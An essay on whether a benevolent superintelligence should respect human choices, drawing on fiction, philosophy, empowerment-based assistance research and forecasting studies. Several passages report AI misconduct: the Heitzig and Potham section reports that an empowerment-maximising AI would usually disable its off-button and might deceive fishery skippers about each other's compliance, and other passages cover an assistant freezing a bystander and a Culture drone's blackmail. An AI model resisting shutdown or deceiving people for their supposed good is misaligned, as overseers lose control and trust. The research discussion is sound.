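Iain M. Banks's Culture novels imagine a society that has lived with kind superintelligences, called Minds, for thousands of years. Its people usually live for about four hundred years in perfect health and then choose to die. When they want something, they ask a Mind. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks writes that the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". It satisfies this urge by sending agents to improve less advanced civilisations.

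In *Amputation of Destiny*, another essay in the series, Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do these good works better and faster themselves. He thinks giving people "cute little roles" won't supply meaning, because the roles aren't needed. He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children defeat a witch with the help of Aslan, a lion who could have done it alone. In his view, even Minds that never meddled would still replace people as the main characters. He would rather keep superintelligences off people's "playing field" and let people gradually become more intelligent themselves, until they can decide what other minds to create.

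But he also remarks that it was rather awful of Aslan to leave Narnia to the witch for a hundred years. An AI that holds back to leave people room will sometimes look just like one that doesn't care. One reader defended the Minds by arguing that conquerors have repeatedly destroyed human civilisations and that people need something like the Minds to stop them. A benevolent AI could reasonably stop massacres but stay out of people's careers, much like the night watchman described earlier.

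In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what purpose people would have in a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Losing paid work would be the smaller part of the problem, because much of what people do in their spare time also has a practical point. They go to the gym to get fit or study to learn Italian, for example, and in Bostrom's world a pill or a brain implant could give them the same results. He thinks some purposes would survive. People could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. They could also keep up traditions, or do things that their friends wanted them in particular to do.

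By this standard the violinist chose well, because his aim is to play Brahms himself, and a machine that plays it perfectly doesn't achieve that. Medicine would be a worse choice. If an AI can cure every patient, a human doctor has nothing to contribute, and the AI could preserve his sense of being useful only by letting some patients stay ill or by deceiving him about who cured them.

Banks describes a deception of this kind in *The Player of Games* (1988). Gurgeh, the best game player in the Culture, is bored. A drone blackmails him into travelling to a cruel empire that chooses its emperor through a vast game, and his success there helps to bring the empire down. The reader learns only at the end that the drone was working for the Minds' side. The matches were real contests and Gurgeh played them himself, but he was wrong about why he was there. People who climb an indoor wall know that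 somebody designed it to be hard and don't mind, so telling people that a challenge was arranged would remove most of its falseness. But it would not make anyone need the result, so the Culture's people would still lack a way to be needed.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that researchers give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He doubted that people could keep a superintelligence submissive, and the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He expected that most AIs with this instinct would want to keep it, because they wouldn't want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

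Fei-Fei Li, who helped start the modern boom in image recognition and spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, preferred aiming for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton's proposal was a simpler version of his own plan to build AI that can pursue only the goals people give it, within fixed safeguards.

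Li points out a real gap in the comparison. A baby controls when its mother wakes up, but she decides where they live and what it eats. Her instincts make her care for it without making her defer to it. Good mothers hold back more as their children grow because the children are becoming able to manage alone. An adult might never reach that stage relative to a superintelligence. Hinton's proposal would fit the case for self-restraint much better if people also grew more capable, as Yudkowsky hopes.

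### Measuring how much a person can do

Some computer scientists have tried to write restraint into an AI's objective. They build assistants that don't guess what a person wants and instead try to increase the number of things the person could bring about. Their usual measure is "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

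*empowerment = max I(A; S)*

Here *A* is the person's action, *S* is the state that follows, and *I* is the mutual information between them, or how much an observer learns about one by seeing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions.

A woman stands in a hallway with two doors that lead to different rooms. Anyone who finds her in one of the rooms can tell which door she took. That answers one yes-or-no question, so her empowerment is 1 bit. With eight doors to eight rooms, it is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one room in eight. If she can reach *n* different outcomes with certainty, her empowerment is log₂ *n* bits. A locked door adds nothing, and neither does a second door to the same room.

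Unreliable doors lower her empowerment. If there are two rooms and she ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time, it falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If eight doors lead to eight rooms at random, it is zero, because her choice has no effect on where she goes. The measure also ignores what the rooms are like, so eight prison cells count the same as eight careers.

### Tests of empowering assistants

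*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with guessing people's goals. In the simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person in a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the blocks surrounded the person at the centre, an assistant that maximised empowerment freed the person to reach the goal in all 100 trials. A goal-guessing assistant also succeeded every time if it had only two candidate goals and one was right. But its success rate fell to 55% if the true goal wasn't on its list, and to 50% if it had to consider every square. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The empowering assistant was slower, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.6 for a well-informed guesser.

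The same researchers then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a reward for keeping the craft controllable. Computing empowerment itself took too long, so the reward used a rough substitute, the spread of places the craft could end up. Players found the task easier with this copilot, but the evidence that they felt more in control was too weak to rely on. Some said it steadied the craft but reduced their ability to steer left and right. When the researchers gave controllability too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

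People want options largely so that they can eventually take one, and an assistant that tries to keep all of a person's options open could discourage them from ever choosing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a couple who have a child can go to far fewer places on holiday, and that nobody wants an AI to discourage them from having one for that reason. Marriage and joining an orchestra also close off options.

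Myers and colleagues also made the method work in more complicated settings by measuring "effective empowerment", the influence of the actions a person actually takes, which is easier to estimate than the influence of the best possible actions. In a cooking game with a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 points with their assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's aims. The researchers proved that raising effective empowerment also raises a lower bound on how well people do at their goals on average, but the proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which real goals are not. The experiments also involved no real people.

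Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to writing code. They trained an assistant to complete a program while the next words were predictable, and to stop where the programmer might have gone several ways. Of 18 people who tried it, 78% preferred it to an ordinary assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. The study used only competition-style programming problems.

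Stopping where a person becomes unpredictable is a clever way for an assistant to find decisions without knowing what anyone wants. On the violinist's withdrawal form, it would fill in his address and leave him to tick "withdraw" or "defer". But predictable choices can matter too. If he has always given in to his father, the assistant could easily predict that he would do so again, and it would write the letter for him.

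### Whose power the assistant increases

An assistant that gives one person more power can take power from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and the user's assistant in 400 small simulated rooms full of boxes. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of rooms, depending on what it was able to do. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. The 96% figure came when the assistant could freeze the bystander, which it did whenever the bystander got near the user. Other assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, or left the bystander shut in a corner because the user wanted nothing there.

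None of the assistants had any reason to hurt the bystander, but their objectives didn't take the bystander into account. When Yang and colleagues had an assistant maximise both people's empowerment, it increased the bystander's in about half of the rooms where the first kind of assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the others. The user did noticeably worse with this assistant.

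When there is more than one person to consider, designers have to decide how to divide power among them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals each person could reach, adjusting for how reliably people choose and how certain the result is. In their test, a simulated person stood behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without guessing where the person wanted to go.

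Their formula is meant to protect each person's last real choice. In its simplest form, a person with *k* sure options adds a penalty of 1/*k*, and the AI tries to keep the total low. Two people with two options each add up to ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI reduces one of them to a single option, that person alone adds 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options the other gains. The protection fails with three people, who start at 1½ with two options each. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two five options each, the total is 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, which counts as an improvement.

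Designers can strengthen the protection by raising the penalty to a higher power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proves that a setting of ξ protects a person's last choice against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who also started with two options. Protecting one person against everyone else alive would take a setting of about 33. At that level, agency begins to work like a limit, but only for someone down to a last choice. The violinist has plenty of other options, so the AI could still trade his orchestra for something else.

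In several of the 2026 paper's results, the AI appears considerate. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, it asks for confirmation once before acting. It also offers a menu short enough for the person to choose from sensibly. But its reason to stay switched on grows stronger as it becomes more useful. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gave them. It would normally allow a pause, unless its help was so valuable that people would lose too much even during a pause.

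The AI might also deceive people about one another. If every skipper in the fishery would respect the quota as long as the others did, the AI could tell each of them that the other nineteen were respecting it, whether or not they were. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this would be bad, since the AI would do so only if the deception increased people's power overall. They want independent experts to try to make the approach fail before anyone relies on it.

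### Freedom that the AI can take back

A superintelligence that restrains itself still has the power it isn't using, so Sparrow would say that it dominates people, however much freedom it leaves them. In practice, the restraint also might not last. If the AI lets the violinist choose because it has concluded that agency is worth more than 30 points, his freedom depends on that conclusion. Better evidence about regret, or a change in the AI's values, could suddenly end that freedom.

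The AI might have a reason to limit its own future choices. People can plan better if they know what it will do, so in Heitzig and Potham's model, an AI that aims to increase people's power makes binding promises whenever it can. If it promised never to interfere with career choices, the violinist could sign a lease near the concert hall without worrying that the AI would change its mind.

In the model, the promises are binding, but nobody could enforce them against a superintelligence in charge of everything. To make its promise reliable, the superintelligence would have to either give people a way to stop it or change itself so that it could no longer interfere. It would have a benevolent reason to hesitate, because people who could stop it from interfering in the violinist's career might also be able to stop it from preventing a war.

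## Can anyone know a person's good better than that person?

All four positions assume that a superintelligence could know what is good for people better than they do. John Stuart Mill argued in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that outsiders usually can't. He had neighbours, moralists and governments in mind, and some of his reasons would not apply to a machine that had managed a person's affairs for years.

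Mill thought an adult should be "the final judge" of what concerns only himself, because he cares most about his own well-being and has far better means of knowing his own feelings and circumstances. Other people's interest in his well-being is "trifling" by comparison, unless they are strongly attached to him. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even when true, may be misapplied to a particular person. Mill's strongest argument was that when the public interferes in personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

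A benevolent AI would care about the violinist, so it falls under Mill's exception for strong attachment. It wouldn't need general presumptions about musicians, because it has read this musician's letters and heard him practise. If its forecasts about him are nearly always right, it is also less likely to interfere wrongly.

Mill's premise about inside knowledge is harder to refute. The AI may know more about the violinist's tendons and bank balance than he does, but it has to infer his feelings, which he knows directly. However, his choice depends largely on how he will feel at forty, which he can't yet know directly.

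One of Mill's claims would stand even if an AI knew a person's good better than that person did. He wrote that the errors a man makes against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him". An AI that accepted this could still give plenty of advice, since Mill was happy for people to press their opinions on a man who hadn't asked for them.

### What a fully informed self would want

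Mill also suggested what "knowing better" might mean. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Later philosophers turned this idea into "full-information" accounts of a person's good. Hardly anyone has been both a doctor and an orchestral violinist, but an AI might be able to work out which life a particular person would prefer if he knew both.

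Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests a person's desires by having the person bring the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", and a desire that survives it is rational. If the violinist's wish to join the orchestra fades once he has properly taken in the salary, the wish was irrational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out an ambiguity in this test. Survival alone might make a desire rational, but then a craving that no fact could shift would be rational too. Or a desire might survive because it was worth having, in which case something other than the test makes it worth having.

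Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagined a person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. In Railton's view, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, A needs a cinema timetable to see a film, but A+ already knows the times.

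In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, an imagined version of Lonnie who does know, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. An AI that knew those facts could judge what is good for Lonnie without considering what Lonnie-Plus would want.

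People can also discover such facts by accident. Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better and choose it the next time he is dehydrated on a trip. The violinist has less chance to learn this way, because the choice between an orchestra and a place at medical school will probably come only once.

Lonnie's case is easy partly because he already wants to feel well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers David, who is also miserable abroad and is about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his flat. If David loves music, a fully informed David would send him to the festival, but that answer depends on what David already wants. Suppose instead that David is indifferent to music and would come to love it only through becoming fully informed. The actual David might then feel nothing at the festival, and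 it is unclear why his informed self's tastes give him a reason to go.

### Whether such an adviser is possible

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". As *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains, Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can distort a person's judgement of another. For example, someone who has spent thirty years as a surgeon can't then experience life in an orchestra as they would have without those years.

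The adviser could instead live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then look back on every life from a standpoint he didn't have while living it. Sobel thought the process might drive the adviser mad. It might also make ordinary life seem so poor that he would judge the actual person better off dead. Even without amnesia, a person's informed self changes over time, so the violinist's informed selves at 26 and 40 may give conflicting advice.

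Connie Rosati published a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else, but it takes one sort of person to appreciate from the inside a life of close attention to other people's feelings, and another sort to appreciate a life of cheerful obtuseness. Rosati argued that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer one.

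Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to a fully informed version of themselves. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends their faults. To understand her situation fully, her informed self has to feel the friends' discomfort, and so wants her to stop. If she lacks that empathy, this wish may not matter to her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. In the same year, Don Loeb thought the informed self would be so different from the real person that its motives, even those on the person's behalf, could hardly settle what was good for them.

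An AI can avoid several of these problems because it doesn't have to be the adviser. It can compare predictions of the violinist's possible lives without living them or forgetting them. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, complains that Sobel and Loeb give an idealised judge human weaknesses, such as going mad. Gwern also rejects the demand that the judge never err, since no moral theory could meet it. A method that ranks most lives correctly and treats a few as incomparable would still be useful.

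In the comments on the *Ideal Advisor* essay, Yudkowsky replies that an adviser shouldn't adopt the enthusiasms of every life it considers. He would think heroin a wonderful idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He thinks the AI should judge his possible futures by his present values, including his present concern for whatever his future selves would want. This works well for heroin but less well for the violinist, who may have no idea yet how much he would care about patients.

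Other philosophers answer Rosati by rejecting her premises. Sarch (2010) denies that a person must be capable of caring about something for it to be good for them. If so, an AI could know that empathy would improve the tactless woman's life even if nothing could make her value it. But the AI would then be relying on an objective list of goods, as in the case of the monk who had never wanted to garden. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* makes a more modest claim, that a person's motives include their ideals about what sort of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, her adviser is appealing to something she already cares about.

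The easiest response is to require less information. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also drops the requirement of complete knowledge and unlimited cognitive ability. Fumagalli defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options, and allows these preferences to be partly inconsistent.

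This is much more plausible, but it leaves a superintelligence less room to know better than the person does. If the violinist's good is what he would want after hearing everything relevant that he can take in, the AI can tell him those things and ask what he wants. Once he has understood them, his actual preference is his informed preference. The AI would have known it sooner, and it would still know better than people who refuse to listen or can't think clearly. But it couldn't honestly claim to know better than a man who has listened carefully and disagreed, unless it could show that he had misunderstood something.

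### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't understand what some experiences are like before having them. Paul asks readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back, but no human can know what it is like, and becoming a vampire would also change what a person wants. Having a first child can be similar. It teaches parents something they could learn in no other way, and it often changes what matters most to them.

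Paul concludes that people can't make such choices by imagining how each life would feel and picking the one they would like best, though they often think they should. A common reply is that they can rely on other people's reports instead. A superintelligence would be extremely good at this. It could find ten thousand parents who had resembled a particular woman before they had children, and use their reports to predict how she would feel as a parent.

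Better predictions don't solve the problem that a person's choice can change his values. Suppose the AI is sure, and right, that the violinist will love whichever career he chooses, medicine or the orchestra, and be glad he gave up the other. He still has to decide which future self's gladness should count. The original forecast of regret at forty also looks weaker as a reason to choose medicine. If he would have no regrets as a doctor only because he had stopped caring about music, then at 26 he might reasonably see that as a further loss.

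Paul suggests that a person decide partly by whether they want to find out who they would become. An AI could describe that future self to them in detail, but they don't yet share that future self's values.

### The same facts in a different order

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be presented in different ways, which may move a person differently. A film of a hospital ward and a table of patient outcomes can both be accurate and vivid, so telling someone to imagine the facts "vividly" doesn't determine which to use.

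The order in which someone learns things can matter as much as the medium. Suppose the AI gives the violinist a perfect simulation of twenty years in each career. On a scale he accepts, the orchestra scores 8 points higher for music, and medicine scores 6 points higher for security (the numbers are invented). Suppose also that, like most people in psychology experiments, he feels losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. He gets used to whichever life he tries first and judges the other by what he would gain and lose by switching.

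| Career he tries first | Gain from switching | Loss from switching, counted double | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra | 6 (security) | 16 (music) | Orchestra |
| Medicine | 8 (music) | 12 (security) | Medicine |

He learns the same facts both times and makes no factual mistake, yet he reaches opposite conclusions. An AI that knew everything about him would know both results, but that wouldn't be enough to determine which was his informed preference.

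The order doesn't always matter. If the orchestra were better by 20 points for music, he would choose it after either sequence, because 20 is more than twice 6. In general, the order decides only when neither career's advantage is more than double the other's. So there can be a clear fact about which of two options a person would prefer when informed if the options are very unequal, but no such fact if they are closely matched.

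Yudkowsky would correct the double counting. In his comments on the *Ideal Advisor* essay, he argues that judging things as gains and losses leads people into inconsistent choices, so an AI would have to convert those judgements into a consistent ranking of outcomes. Without the doubling, the orchestra wins by 8 to 6. That seems right for money, since having had £100 yesterday is no reason to value it more today. But people also grow attached to a town or a friend, and would refuse to swap either for a slightly better one. An AI that treats all attachment as an error makes a value judgement that no fact about the violinist can settle.

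Railton acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote. He says that giving someone the information needed to reveal their interests may disturb their psychology and so change those interests, much as an instrument can disturb what it measures. He doesn't think this justifies general scepticism, but he recommends caution about claims that ignore it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known plan for building an idealised adviser into a superintelligence has to deal with all of these difficulties for billions of people at once. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says his "volition" is for box B.

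In everyday life, Yudkowsky would let Fred overrule anyone who claimed to know his volition. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling. But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly, then granted it because Fred indignantly told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and the genie shooting Fred.

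For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want under a list of conditions:

| Condition | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| If we knew more | Corrects mistaken beliefs, such as Fred's about the diamond |
| Thought faster | Works out what people would prefer after longer and better thinking |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Discounts motives people disown, such as the hatred behind Fred's plan to kill a man called Steve |
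| Had grown up farther together | Models people influencing one another, instead of each deciding alone in a padded cell |
| Where the extrapolation converges | Leaves options open if the result depends on decisions people haven't made yet |
| Where our wishes cohere | Looks for strong agreement that no strong disagreement counters |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Leaves out desires that people would want it to leave out |
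| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | Lets the result rewrite or replace the procedure |

The last condition makes the procedure only a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a different procedure, a constitution, or no such AI, in which case the system would shut itself down.

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far the AI should trust its own answer. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the news about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. The distance is medium if a person would need years of education to see the point, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

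These measures should weaken the AI's reasons to do something much faster than its reasons to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would enormously value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. While revising the essay, he moved these rules out of the basic procedure because they might make it too hard for people to agree on a better one.

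### Which objections carry over

The *Ideal Advisor* essay argues that extrapolated volition is less vulnerable to Sobel's objections than Railton's theory is. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so a single clear counterexample would damage his definition. Yudkowsky needs only a method that gets close enough to be useful.

The essay suggests that an AI could simulate many versions of a person, developed from different ages along different paths, and have some of them vote and make trades in a kind of parliament, a model Bostrom proposed. This gives versions that disagree a way to settle their differences without amnesia. But none of the members could compare their own life with every other, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, the insane versions could win the vote. Simulations that detailed might also be people, with interests of their own. One commenter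 asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts a vote among people as settling whose well-being matters more.

In the example of the two careers, Yudkowsky would record the two opposite results as spread and leave the violinist's options open. That is sensible, but the AI would then hold back in the sort of close decision where people most want help.

The designers' choices matter too. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers must start with some definition of volition before the AI can use people's volitions to find a better one. He also accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions, each endorsed by people's volitions as extrapolated under that definition. The violinist's extrapolated wish might then depend on a programmer's early choice about how to treat attachment.

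### When idealised wishes conflict

Idealised people might still disagree. Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority to win, and wrote that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If each weak preference counts as 1, each strong one has to count as more than 6 for the minority to prevail. The AI would need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and knowing more about each person doesn't by itself provide a common unit for measuring them.

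Some conflicts would disappear if everyone got their own way separately. If half of humanity wanted to live for a thousand years and half wanted to die at ninety, both could. That wouldn't work if the second half, on reflection, wanted nobody to live for a thousand years. In such cases the AI would find no coherent wish and wouldn't act on either. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". This is a good safety feature, but doing nothing would still favour the second half, since people would go on dying at about the age they do now.

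In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered two alternatives that rely less on what people want. Under "moral rightness", the AI would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right, and then do it. Designers wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, or how far. But there may be no moral facts for the AI to find, or the facts may be unwelcome. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might take people apart and use their matter to make something that could feel more pleasure.

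Under "moral permissibility", the AI would do what humanity's extrapolated volition favours, as long as this isn't morally wrong. If most people would still want to persecute a minority after ideal reflection, the AI would refuse. If the best act required everyone to give up their lives, it could choose a lesser act that people preferred, provided morality allows this. Bostrom's proposal protects against cruel wishes better than extrapolated volition alone, but only if the AI understands morality. Neither alternative helps much with the violinist. Both careers are permissible, so under moral permissibility the AI would still go by what people would want.

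### Knowledge that no one has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a different argument against central authorities in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why and without a planner having to collect what they know.

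Hayek was writing about planning an economy, but a person's good also depends on local details, such as how his father will sound on the phone when he hears about the orchestra. A superintelligence could collect far more of these details than any ministry, especially if everyone already talked to it all day. Hayek's argument is therefore weaker against an AI than against a government planner, but an AI could collect that much only by watching people very closely.

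A stronger version is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Fumagalli cites the economist Douglas Bernheim for a similar claim about preferences, that people often combine the many aspects of their experience into a judgement only when they have to choose. If so, an AI that scanned the violinist's brain on Monday might find no ranking of the two careers, because he won't rank them until Friday, when he has to sign the form. The AI might still predict the ranking. But if the AI presents the options on Friday, and his ranking depends on how they are presented, the AI is helping to determine the ranking it predicts.

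### Making something good by choosing it

Some philosophers go further and hold that an option can be good for someone partly because that person chose it. Mill quoted Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that a person's proper end is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers. Mill also wrote that a sensible person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself.

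The philosopher Ruth Chang has worked out a more exact version. Suppose the violinist thinks neither career is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for doctors would make medicine the better choice. It seems absurd that so small a sum would settle it, so the careers probably aren't equal either. Chang says that such options are "on a par". When a person's reasons don't settle which option to choose, she argues, he can commit himself to one and thereby give himself a new reason for it. On her view, if the violinist commits himself to the orchestra, that commitment makes it better for him than medicine.

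A sceptic will say that he has just talked himself into it. Others think the £500 shows only that the comparison is vague, or that he hasn't thought hard enough. Chang's view also applies only to options that are already close, so it doesn't cover cases like Lonnie's, where committing himself to milk wouldn't have cured him.

If the view is right, it limits what an AI could know. The philosopher David Enoch, in a passage that Gwern quotes, compares idealising a person's responses to checking the battery in a watch. People check it because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it became three o'clock whenever the watch showed three, nobody would have a reason to correct the watch. Similarly, an AI has something to correct when the violinist is wrong about his tendons or his salary. But if both careers would be good and his commitment makes one of them better for him, then before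 he commits there is no fact about which is better for him to get wrong.

Yudkowsky, too, expects that people will have to answer some moral questions "the hard way, by making the decision". He doesn't think an AI can look up an answer that can only be reached by deciding.

The AI might still predict on Thursday that the violinist will choose the orchestra on Friday and commit himself to it for life. But it couldn't make that commitment by signing for him, just as a registrar who is sure that a couple will say "I do" can't marry them the night before.

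## How well people and machines judge human interests today

The violinist can only predict how he will feel at forty. Psychologists call this an affective forecast. They test these forecasts by asking people how an event will make them feel, then asking how they feel after it happens.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes a simulated dating game in which every student who made a forecast expected to be in a better mood after winning a date than after losing one, and on average the winners were in a better mood than the losers. People can also usually predict which emotion they will feel, although complicated social situations may mislead them. For example, women who read about a job interview with sexually harassing questions predicted that they would mainly feel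 angry, but women who actually went through such an interview mainly felt afraid.

The most common mistake people make when predicting their feelings is to overestimate how much an event will affect them, which Wilson and Gilbert call the "impact bias". College football fans expected a win to make them happier the next day than it did. Other researchers have found the same bias in people facing breakups, election defeats and the results of HIV tests. People who imagine an event tend to forget everything else that will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how quickly they will adapt. The bias also affects what they do. In one experiment, students who imagined losing a dating game chose a larger dose of a mood-lifting herbal drug than students who had just lost.

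Part of the bias may come from how researchers ask the question. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, surveyed students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election. They asked half of the students how happy they would feel "in general" if Barack Obama won, and the other half how happy they would feel about his winning. One to three days after the election, the students rated their happiness, again either in general or about the result. Among the 394 students with a clear favourite, those who predicted and then reported their feelings about the result were accurate. Those who predicted and reported their general happiness overestimated how much the result would affect it. Most people took the general question to mean how they would feel while thinking about the election.

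Wilson and Gilbert rejected this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, miscoding others and pooling experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. But Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, and think only that the usual method exaggerates the error. Later work also makes it harder to generalize about how well people predict their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that people sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that people predict the strength of a feeling better than how often they will have it or how long it will last.

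So "you will regret it by forty" could be true for the violinist in two ways. He might feel a sharp regret whenever he thinks about medical school but think about it only twice a year, or the regret might spoil most of his days. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, people still felt intensely sad and angry when asked about them, but their day-to-day mood was the same as before. An AI that forecasts regret should therefore include how often he will feel it.

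People's forecasts of their feelings can still be useful for choosing a career. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, medical students who predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately were more satisfied with their hospital training programmes several months later. This is only a correlation, and good forecasters may simply cope well. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* uses a meta-analysis to argue that people forecast their feelings about experiences that change them no worse than about ordinary ones, even though L. A. Paul's worry about such experiences might seem to rule out good forecasts for the biggest decisions.

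Outsiders sometimes have better evidence about a person's interests than the person does. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating study in which some students read a profile of the person they were about to meet, and others read another student's account of a date with that person. Students who read the account forecast more accurately how their own dates would go, even though students expected the profile to be more useful. An AI could draw on the accounts of thousands of former orchestral players, which would give it an advantage over a young man imagining his future on his own.

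### Predicting what a relative would want

Relatives have both the motive and the inside knowledge that Mill thought most outsiders lacked. Medicine provides the best test of their judgement, because most American states tell doctors to ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a 2006 review of 16 studies. These studies put hypothetical cases to patients and separately asked their relatives or other chosen representatives to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, the representatives were right about 68% of the time.

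Representatives the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. In the review, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies, includes a small 1994 study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them considerably better. According to *I Wish I Knew*, though, the main effect of these conversations may be that fewer relatives admit they don't know.

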